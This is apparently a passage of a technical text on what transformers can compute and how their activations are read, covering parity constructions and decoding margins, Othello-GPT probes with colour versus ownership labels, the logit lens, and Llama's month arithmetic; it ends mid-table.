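The questions and options are the same in every column. Reordering the options under the labels A to D made almost no difference, so none of these models simply favours one letter. But the two smaller models seem to match options to labels much better when the labels are ones that often appear in real tests.

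Some of the models' errors may be due to format. The scoring used only the top-ranked token, so a model that could identify the right answer might have been marked wrong for producing the more usual label "A" or the first token of the answer itself. On the harder questions, Qwen got only 18% right with random letters, less than the 25% expected from picking an option at random, so it must sometimes have produced something other than an option label or favored a wrong one. Llama lost only 7 points on the easier questions and 10 on the harder ones, so it is the only one of the three that can use unfamiliar labels nearly as well as familiar ones.

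## Transformers that recognise parity

A string of bits has odd *parity* if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise, so 10110 is odd and 1001 is even. For two bits, odd parity is XOR. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so no bit can be ignored. Since there are only two answers, the decoding rule doesn't have to handle synonyms or words that mean neither answer, and someone only has to choose a threshold for a single number.

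### From a number to a verdict

A network *recognises* a set of strings if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The usual convention turns the network's final score s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), the softmax formula for two outputs with scores s and 0. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, accept a string when this probability is above ½. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, round it to 0 or 1 and count exactly ½ as acceptance. Both rules depend only on the sign of s and differ only when s is zero.

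Chiang and Cholak define parity as the set of strings with an odd number of 1s, while Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, defines it as the set of strings with an even number. Exchanging "accept" and "reject" turns a network for one set into a network for the other. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 on the input reverses the correct answer for strings of odd length but not for strings of even length, where the number of 0s is odd exactly when the number of 1s is.

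### What Hahn's limit bounds

Hahn proved two limits. The first is a limit on accuracy under hard attention, where each head copies from the one position with the highest attention score. An adversary can fix a small share of the bits so that every head attends to one of a few positions, and the output then doesn't depend on most of the other bits. Such a transformer must therefore get some long strings wrong.

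The second limit concerns soft attention, the kind real models use, which takes a weighted average over all positions. If the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, each position's weight is at most a constant divided by the length n, so changing one symbol before the last changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. If the output step is also smooth, then for large n, an odd string and an even string that differ only in one such symbol get almost the same probabilities.

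Hahn's theorem bounds the *cross-entropy*, the same loss as for modular addition but with logarithms to base 2, so the unit is a bit. On a yes-or-no question, a network that always assigns probability ½ to each answer has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Hahn had the transformer predict the next symbol of a string that could end only after an even number of 1s, and proved that its cross-entropy approaches chance level as the string grows. The theorem does not bound accuracy, because two probabilities can be very close and still lie on opposite sides of ½. Hahn said so explicitly and noted that equally strong limits for soft attention would have settled a major open problem in complexity theory.

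### A network that is always right and barely confident

Chiang and Cholak then hand-built a two-layer transformer that classifies every string correctly. Its input is a marker at position 0 followed by the bits. The input has n positions, including the marker, and k of the bits are 1s. Besides its symbol, each position i carries a *position code* made of two numbers, i/n and cos(iπ), which is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

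1. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all positions. Attention can only average, so the head obtains k/n instead of k. It also obtains 1/n, because there is one marker.
2. The feed-forward step looks for the position whose number equals the count. The expression max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) is 1 when i = k and 0 at every other position. The network computes it divided by n, so it writes 1/n at position k and 0 elsewhere.
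3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first's, which gives a positive score if k is odd and a negative one if k is even.

For the string 101, k is 2, so the network marks position 2. The 0 at that position doesn't matter, because the network uses positions to measure k. Position 2 is even, so the score is negative and the network rejects the string.

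When n is even, the score is 2 tanh(c)/n² for strings of odd parity and −2 tanh(c)/n² for strings of even parity, where the constant c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. The formula for odd n is more complicated, but the sign is still correct. The results for c = 1 are as follows:

| Bits in the string | Probability of accepting an odd string | Probability of accepting an even string | Cross-entropy |
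|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.933 bits |
| 19 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.997 bits |
| 99 | 0.50004 | 0.49996 | 0.9999 bits |
| 999 | 0.5000004 | 0.4999996 | 0.999999 bits |

Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and its accuracy was perfect. Its cross-entropy approaches 1 bit as the strings get longer, as Hahn's theorem requires. A larger c hardly helps, because tanh(c) never exceeds 1. Multiplying the last weight by 10,000 would make the network almost certain on 19-bit strings, but it would accept 999-bit strings of odd parity with a probability of only 0.504.

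This network has almost the same loss as one that always answers ½. Training works by lowering the loss, so it only weakly favours the perfect network. Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn parity with any of the settings they tried. They treat recognising a set, achieving low cross-entropy on it and learning it as three separate questions.

### Threshold and margin

*Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) defines two standards for when a function f represents a yes-or-no function g. f *sign-represents* g if f(x) > 0 exactly when g(x) = 1. f represents g with threshold τ and *margin* γ if f(x) is at least τ + γ whenever g(x) = 1, and at most τ − γ whenever g(x) = 0.

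Let the threshold be ½ and the required margin 0.01, so that the margin rule requires an acceptance probability of at least 0.51 for odd strings and at most 0.49 for even ones. By the threshold rule, the network above recognises parity at every length. By the margin rule, it passes at 5 bits, where the probabilities are 0.511 and 0.489, but fails at 7 bits. At 19 bits they are 0.501 and 0.499, so it gives no valid answer on any string of that length. The weights, inputs and scores are the same under both rules.

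The threshold rule is reasonable in exact arithmetic, but it lacks a margin to protect against noise, like the gap between the low and high voltages of gate G. For example, half precision, a common 16-bit format, can only represent numbers near ½ in steps of about 0.0005 upwards and 0.00025 downwards. If the final probabilities were stored in this format, they would all round to exactly ½ for 99-bit strings, so the rule "above ½" would reject every string and the rule "½ or more" would accept every string. Sampling is also impractical, since even for 19-bit strings it would take about 750,000 draws for the majority answer to be right 95% of the time.

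### Two ways to restore the margin

*Layer normalisation* is a standard step that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak store every value together with its negative, which makes the mean zero, and add a layer that reduces the vector to s, −s and zeros.

With 18 entries, the variance of this vector is s²/9. If ε is zero, normalisation divides s by |s|/3, which gives 3 or −3 however small s was. The probabilities become 0.953 and 0.047 at every length, and a larger output weight can push them arbitrarily close to 1 and 0. This doesn't contradict Hahn's argument, which requires smooth steps, because normalisation with ε = 0 magnifies tiny differences without limit. Normalisation in effect computes the sign of s, so the network now applies the threshold that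 the decoding rule applied before.

In practice ε is never zero. If we apply only this last step to the scores above with ε = 0.00001, a typical value, the probability for an odd string is 0.75 at 19 bits, 0.51 at 99 bits and 0.5001 at 999 bits. Chiang and Cholak found the same pattern when they measured the full network. A positive ε lowered the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still climbed towards 1 bit as the strings got longer.

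A different position code can also restore the margin. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) presents a four-layer transformer for parity that uses soft attention and no layer normalisation. Unlike i/n, its position codes don't depend on the length of the string, but they grow with the position. The attention scores can therefore grow too, so a head can put nearly all its weight on one position in a string of any length. For long enough strings, the final number is at least some fixed positive constant when the count is even and 0 when it is odd, so a threshold at half that constant has a margin that doesn't shrink. Hahn's bound on the weights doesn't apply because it assumes bounded attention scores.

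### One token per string or one per bit

So far each bit has been a token. If every 19-bit string instead has its own token, the vocabulary has 524,288 entries. The look-up table can then store +1 for each odd string and −1 for each even one, and the rest of the network only has to pass that number on. Accuracy is perfect and the margin can be arbitrarily wide, but whoever filled in the table has already computed the parity of every string. If training filled it in, the training data had to include every string, since nothing about one token indicates the parity of another.

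With one token per bit, the table has entries only for 0, 1 and the marker, so the network has to combine entries to compute the parity. With two bits per token, the table can hold the parity of 00, 01, 10 and 11. This halves the number of tokens, but the network still has to combine their parities. Both the table and the two-layer network satisfy the encode-run-decode equation for 19-bit strings, but they use different algorithms, and no finite table covers strings of every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat each character as a token and leave tokenisation out of their survey, so its results apply to the encoding with one token per bit.

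### Turing completeness and its conventions

The same choices matter for the broader claim that transformers are *Turing complete*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a family of networks is Turing complete if it can recognise exactly the sets that Turing machines can. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved this for transformers with hard attention and position codes. Their transformer produces one output vector for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. It retrieves the contents of a memory cell by attending to the last step at which the machine visited that cell.

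This requires numbers of unlimited precision, since the network has to distinguish any two positions. Pérez and colleagues had already shown that without position codes, their transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols. The strings 10 and 1100 are both half 1s, so the output must be the same for both, although the first has an odd number of 1s and the second an even number. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position codes, and a symbol together with its code is just a symbol from a larger alphabet, so the same result applies and fixed-precision transformers are not Turing complete.

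The output convention also affects what a transformer is said to compute. Pérez and colleagues let the network run for any number of steps and count a string as accepted if an output vector ever falls in a specified set of final vectors. Hahn's set-up requires the transformer to answer as soon as it has read the input. The same kind of network can therefore be Turing complete under the first convention and fail at parity under the second.

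### Can "too simple to solve the task" be made exact?

To "disallow the possibility of cheating", Pérez and colleagues explicitly require the usual safeguard, a simple encoder and decoder. A Turing machine must be able to compute the symbol vectors and position codes, and check whether a vector is in the final set, in *linear time*, meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of its input.

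Without some such rule, a position code can do the whole computation. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, prove that one layer can output any function f of the input length if the position code is unrestricted. Position i gets the number i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1), so the average of the first n numbers is f(n). For f(n) = n², the first three numbers are 1, 7 and 19, and their average is 9, which is f(3). The network only takes an average, even if f is a function that no computer could calculate.

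The linear-time rule excludes that and is strict enough for Turing completeness, but it is too weak for parity, an easier task that itself takes only linear time. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, can store a whole string as a single number in base 4, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0. Pérez and colleagues describe this encoding when they recall an older proof. If we define the final set as the numbers with an odd count of 3s, checking membership takes linear time. The recogniser then satisfies the rule and classifies every string correctly, although the network only stores the input and the decoder does all the counting.

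The position code cos(iπ) in the two-layer network is harder to judge. It is easy to compute and doesn't depend on the bits, but it gives the parity of every possible count of 1s at the matching position. The network still has to find the count, so most people would probably allow it. But if we leave the 0s out of the input and write 1011 as 111, the last position's number is the count, and the same code already gives the answer there. So we can't judge a position code separately from the token encoding.

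Hsu measures how complicated the decoder must be for transformers with one layer. A head that averages four bits outputs 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and the correct parity alternates from each value to the next. A function that computes parity from this average must therefore change sign four times, or n times for n bits. A polynomial of degree p can change sign at most p times, so the decoder must become more complicated as the strings get longer.

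Hsu proves a general version for decoders that divide one polynomial by another, both of degree at most p. If such a decoder sign-represents parity on the output of h attention heads, then

h × p ≥ n/4.

With 5 heads, for example, 100 bits require a decoder of degree at least 5, and 1,000 bits require at least 50. Longer vectors don't lower the required degree. Kozachinskiy and colleagues had shown that no one-layer transformer of fixed size recognises parity at all lengths, and this inequality adds the trade-off between the number of heads and the decoder's degree. For decoders that are small neural networks, Hsu's bound weakens as the margin shrinks.

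The safeguard can be made exact once we choose a task, a type of network and a measure of complexity. If a one-layer network has few heads and a decoder of high degree, Hsu's inequality gives good reason to attribute the computation to the decoder. The inequality doesn't supply a measure for every network. In the two-layer construction, the decoder needs only the sign of one output number, and the position code is the doubtful part.

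### How the results stand in 2026

Kolaitis and Sengupta compare transformers with families of logic circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. AC⁰ circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates and cannot compute parity. TC⁰ circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, and can compute parity. Some of the transformers generate intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before their final output.

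| Precision | Intermediate tokens for input length n | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, or about log n | Only sets in AC⁰, so not parity |
| About log n bits | None, or about log n | Only sets in TC⁰ |
| About log n bits | Polynomial in n | Exactly the sets a computer can decide in polynomial time |
| About log n bits | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

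The third row applies to a form of hard attention that averages over tied positions, and the other rows apply to soft attention. The verdicts come from rounding, with no required margin.

The last row is based on *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), whose result also depends on how the input is written. The class of transformers it studies is Turing complete when the input repeats a single symbol, so that 5 is written as five identical marks. The class is not Turing complete for arbitrary strings unless the network also receives codes for the distance between positions.

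The result changes again if the top-scoring token must beat every other by a fixed margin at each step. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that no single transformer of the type they study is Turing complete under this rule, even with unlimited precision and a chain of thought. On a long enough input, changing one early symbol shifts the scores by less than the margin, so the transformer produces the same tokens and the same answer for both versions of the input, even when the answers should differ. They note that the result does not hold for the highest-score rule. It also assumes a position code that keeps the attention scores bounded, so it doesn't cover the growing codes of Kozachinskiy and colleagues.

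Qiao and colleagues also prove that fixed-precision transformers become Turing complete as part of an agent, a program that calls them in a loop and keeps the results in an external memory. The agent's other tools run in linear time and don't depend on which Turing machine it imitates. In their experiments on arithmetic, the tools only fetched two numbers with the operator between them and wrote the result back, while a language model chose the operator and did the calculation. However, the unlimited memory is outside the transformer, so only the agent as a whole is Turing complete.

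## Othello-GPT and the choice of labels for hidden activations

Hidden activations also need labels, but no user or training text supplies them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had to choose these labels for Othello-GPT, a small transformer they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

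Othello-GPT has eight layers, with 512 activations per token after each layer, and one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the list of squares played, with no board, colours or rules. In new games, its top-scoring next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also trained a version without the games that open on square C5, one of four possible first moves. That version's error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

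### What the first probes found

Whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board, so Li and colleagues tested whether the state of the board could be predicted from the network's activations. They used *probes*, small models that predict a chosen label from activations. They recorded one layer's activations at many points in many games, used the rules to work out what was on a given square each time, and trained a probe to predict it, keeping the network's own weights fixed. They then tested the probe on positions it had not seen.

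A *linear* probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the 512 activations and picks the label with the highest score. A *non-linear* probe first computes a set of weighted sums, called hidden units, sets the negative ones to zero, and then uses weighted sums of the results as the label scores. With enough hidden units, it can approximate almost any rule for assigning labels to activations.

The labels were "black", "white" and "empty". These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

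| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Non-linear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The linear probe did only slightly better than a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random. About 53% of the squares were empty, so such a probe would misclassify about 23.5% of all squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

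### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same trained network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, but only 75.0% with "black" and "white". A non-linear probe reached 98.7% with "black" and "white".

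To convert one pair of labels into the other, we need to know whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Ownership | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

Disc colour again follows the exclusive-or pattern. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ.

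Suppose the activations contain m and t as separate numbers. A linear probe for colour computes am + bt + k, with constants a, b and k, and classifies a disc as black when the result is positive. The results for the two black cases are a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k. The results for the two white cases also add up to 2k. Both black results must be positive, which requires k > 0, and both white results must be negative, which requires k < 0, so no choice of constants works. A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units, because max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

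Conversely, if a network stored colour and turn, a linear probe could read the colour but not the ownership. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on the choice of labels as well as the activations. In principle, a network could store both ownership and colour in 512 activations, and linear probes would then succeed with either pair of labels. The 75% result is good evidence that this network does not store colour separately.

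If we looked only at positions where black is to move, "mine" would mean the same as "black", and a linear probe would do equally well with either label. The probe does worse with colour labels because it has to use the same weights on both players' turns. Changing the labels from ownership to colour therefore regroups the four cases in the table, unlike swapping the names of two voltages. As with the three-level gate, the new grouping gives a different function.

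The rules of Othello help explain why training would favour tracking ownership. A legal move traps "yours" discs between two "mine" discs, whichever colour is playing, so a network that tracks ownership can use the same weights for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

They took the result as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, since "black" and "white" had seemed the obvious labels. They also gave an example where the natural label is less clear. A network that computes gravity might have a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The network would then represent distance non-linearly but squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, linearly.

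### How much of the work the probe does

A more powerful probe is more likely to have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the first Othello result, in which the non-linear probe may have computed the board state.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself has learned. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then created a *control task* by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. These tags played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe could get them right only by learning which tag went with which word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy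 on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe predicted random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second.

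*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline, but criticises this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas its random tag never changes, so the best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. A probe that scores low on the control task is therefore bad at memorising, but it may still be able to compute something from context.

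That matters for Othello because the exclusive-or requires hardly any memorising, so even a probe with ten hidden units can compute it. The untrained network is a more useful baseline here. Its activations also carry some information about the moves, but the non-linear probe got 25.4% of the squares wrong when reading them, so the probe could not reconstruct the board by itself. Othello-GPT does track the board, as the first result indicated. Most plausibly, it works out who owns each disc, and the non-linear probe then combines ownership with turn to get the colour.

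*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control task that assigns one random label to all activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a control probe can succeed only by recovering the position. A similar control could be useful for Othello, where the position in the move list usually reveals whose turn it is.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, instead asks how much of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. Garg trained predictors on a summary of the moves that records whether anyone has played on a square, who did and how long ago. The best predictor was about 80% accurate, and a probe has to beat that before its score shows that the network tracks flips.

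| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

With colour labels, the linear probe's accuracy of 74.5% is below the floor, so it gives no reason to think that the network tracks flips. Without the floor for comparison, that score might have been mistaken for a partial success. With ownership labels, the probe covers 92% of the distance from the floor to perfect accuracy.

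### What changing the activations adds

A probe can show that information is present even if the network doesn't use it, as later examples from Llama illustrate. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations would change the predicted moves. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe decoded a different disc there. If the network uses this information, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

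Nanda and colleagues did the same with one addition per layer. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" weights for that square to the activations. If the altered board had *n* legal moves, both teams took the *n* top-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out.

| Average errors per board | No change to activations | Non-linear probe, colour labels | Linear probe, ownership labels |
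|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves, since it can't have seen those boards in training.

However, the success of these interventions is not a reason to prefer either set of labels. On black's turn, changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" is the same as changing it from black to white, so we predict the same new moves with either set. The ownership labels are better because they give a simpler rule for editing the activations. The same addition turns a disc into "mine" on every turn, whereas turning a disc black requires adding the "mine" weights on black's turns and the "yours" weights on white's. This advantage disappears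 if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for matching activations to variables may allow too many claims about what a network represents, and non-linear alignment maps are the extreme case.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. Removing the directions (fixed patterns of increases and decreases across the activations) that a linear ownership probe uses, then training a new probe on what is left, lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 33%. So the layer tested contains no second linear copy of ownership. The test could not have detected a separate copy of colour, because a linear ownership probe can't read one, but the failure of the linear colour probes is already evidence against one.

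### Other labels for the same activations

Linear probes can read labels other than "mine" and "yours" from Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also show which discs the latest move flipped. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes to separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that would be legal only on the opponent's turn. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses these distinctions.

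Cao and colleagues also describe earlier work by Vafa and others that shows why being able to read the board from the activations is not enough. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not do this.

The size of the labelled unit is another choice. An ordinary linear probe treats "C4 is mine" as a single item and needs 64 × 3 = 192 directions for the whole board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that combines one vector for each square with one for each label. Like the linear probe, it reached 99% accuracy, but with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304, and interventions based on it left almost no errors. They could recover the original directions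 from the new probe, so the two descriptions are compatible. The newer one also captures structure that the directions for different squares share.

For other games, a single square may be the wrong unit to label. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents the board by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than cell by cell. A researcher who labelled each cell separately, as in the Othello work, could miss this.

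The directions also depend on the token encoding. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and "Iago", the same game with its square tokens scrambled. They compared the directions for the same square and label in the two games by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.03, no better than chance. After they rotated one game's whole set of directions, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions.

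They then ran ordinary games through the network and applied a single rotation to the activations at one layer. This made the network predict the matching Iago moves almost perfectly when the rotation was applied at any layer except the last. So there may be no fixed direction for "C4 is mine", but the relations among the directions stay the same when the tokens change. In the modular-addition network, simple algebra shows that relabelling preserves the ratios between frequencies. Here the two encodings give the network different inputs, so only an experiment could show that the relations stay the same.

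One can also compare networks without labelling their activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps that turn one model's final activations into another's. They found some of these maps with a method that uses no matched pairs of activations. The aligned activations were very similar, which they consider stronger evidence for an internal board than probes had provided. Because this comparison uses no labels, it avoids the choice between colour and ownership, but it also can't be used to determine which of them the shared activations stand for. Final activations that support the same predictions would also be somewhat similar whether or not the models represent a board.

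### Reading a middle layer in the output vocabulary

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no probe. Vectors from earlier layers have the same number of entries as the final one, so we can put them through the output table and see which token scores highest. The lens thus takes a mapping that the network normally applies only to the final vector and uses it to label vectors that the network normally passes on to further layers.

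Othello-GPT's output table works quite well on hidden activations. When Nanda and colleagues applied it after the first layer, the top-scoring move was illegal 21.5% of the time. This rate fell to 7.9% after the fourth layer and 0.1% after the eighth. For vectors from an untrained network, it was 85.6%.

They also used the lens and their probes to test whether the board or the legal moves come first. From about the middle of the game, the lens often showed all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the whole board right. This held even when they required only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a shortcut may be enough to find the moves. But changing the board in the second half of the game still changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network was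 still using the board.

The lens is less reliable in language models. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, notes that training does not prepare middle layers for the output table. It therefore uses only the last ten layers, and treats the results as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

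We can also score tokens for a hidden vector by using the input look-up table in reverse. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same table for input and output, but Llama and Mistral use two different ones. In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) present a tool that can decode any hidden vector with either table. They found that early layers are much easier to read with the input table and later layers with the output table. They also observed that vectors throughout the network often contain both the current token and the next one.

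The two tables can therefore give different words for the same vector. Suppose the text is "The capital of Italy is" and the vector at "is" has two entries, 2 and 1.

| Table | Entry for "is" | Entry for "Rome" | Score of "is" | Score of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Output | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

We read this layer as "is", the word that has just come in, if we use the input table, and as "Rome", the word about to come out, if we use the output table. Both readings are valid, so someone who reports that the layer "contains Rome" should also say which table they used.

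By default, InTraVisTo blends the two tables, and the output table's share grows steadily from zero at the bottom of the network to one at the top. In the example, the scores are equal when that share is one third. In a model with 30 layers, the display would therefore change from "is" to "Rome" at layer 10 even if the vector stayed the same at every layer. Anyone using the display to find when the model arrives at an answer would need to check that the change also appears with a fixed table.

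Brunello and colleagues also tested a reading by intervention. They asked a Mistral model to reverse 13843234, and it wrote 43234381, with the 8 and the 3 near the end swapped. The decoded output of one late feed-forward step contained an "8" at the point where the model went wrong. When they inserted the vector for "8" there, the model wrote 432348313, which has those two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the vector for "8" can make the model write 8. It is weaker evidence that the original activation stood for 8, because the experimenters supplied the new vector.

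Other versions of the lens add computation before the output table. The *tuned lens* trains a separate linear translation for each layer, so that the decoded probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses this lens and finds that early layers favour very common words, which later layers replace with rarer ones that fit the context. Some of this may come from the translation, whose constant term can favour common words whatever the vector is. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) also tries a "coda lens" on Huginn, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. This lens passes each hidden vector through the model's own closing block of two transformer layers before applying the output table. The decoded words may be easier to interpret, but as with a non-linear probe, they may depend more on the decoder's own computation.

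## Llama reasoning about months and digits

To find the month six months after August, we can picture the months in a circle and move six places on to February, which is addition modulo 12. We can also turn August into 8, add 6 by ordinary addition to get 14, and convert 14 back into February. Both methods always give the same answer, so we can't tell from a model's correct answers which algorithm it uses.

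In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) concluded that Llama-3.1 8B uses ordinary addition rather than rotation around a circle. Rotation was a reasonable guess because earlier studies had found months and weekdays arranged in circles inside language models, and the small network trained on modular addition adds by rotating.

### Questions that run past December

They asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?", using every starting month and every offset from one to twenty-four. They asked similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and gave it every sum from 1 + 1 to 100 + 100.

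| Task | Prompts | Accuracy | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum runs past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

Three months after June falls within the same year (6 + 3 = 9), but three months after November runs into the next (11 + 3 = 14). On a circle, both questions are the same rotation, so they should be equally hard. The gap in difficulty is therefore evidence against the circle, but it isn't decisive, because the harder group also contains nearly all the long offsets.

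### What the intermediate sum does in another prompt

Feucht and colleagues searched the activations at the last token of the prompt for three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. For each variable, they trained a linear alignment map, which picks out up to 16 directions in the activations, and tested it with interchange interventions. For example, if they copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", Llama should answer December.

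Just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked in 93% of tests, and swapping the offset worked in 98%. After that step, swapping the starting month mostly failed, while swapping the answer worked in 85% of tests. This suggests that the step combines the two inputs, but it doesn't show how, because a swapped answer leads to February whether the activations hold 14 or 2.

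The more informative experiments moved activations between month questions and addition prompts. The two readings then make different predictions.

| Change at layer 18 | If Llama adds modulo 12 | If Llama adds ordinary numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt | 2, if any number | 14 | 14, sometimes 114 |
| Copy sums of 3 and 15 from month questions into addition prompts | The same number both times | 3 and 15 | 3 and 15 |
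| Copy the sum from "6+8=" into a month question | Nothing definite | February | February |

Copying a sum from the month task into the addition task produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made Llama more likely to output a month. In the other direction, Llama output the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. These results are strong because Feucht and colleagues had trained each map on only one task, not on moving sums between tasks.

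The result for 3 and 15 is the most informative. Both sums lead to March, so a variable that counts modulo 12 has the same value for both, whatever we call that value. The two readings group the cases differently, as XOR and OR did for the gate with three voltage levels.

Copying also helped locate errors. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When the team copied the sum from wrongly answered questions into an addition prompt, Llama gave the correct number (30 in this example) 63% of the time. So Llama often adds correctly and then fails to turn 30 into June. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it converts the sum to a month.

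### Adding on several circles

There are circles in the mechanism after all, but they are circles for numbers, not months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the idea for general readers. Llama represents a number by its position on several circles of different sizes, and each position is the remainder after dividing by the size of the circle. To add two numbers, it adds their positions on every circle separately. For 6 + 8, this gives:

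| Size of circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Possible sums from 2 to 36 |
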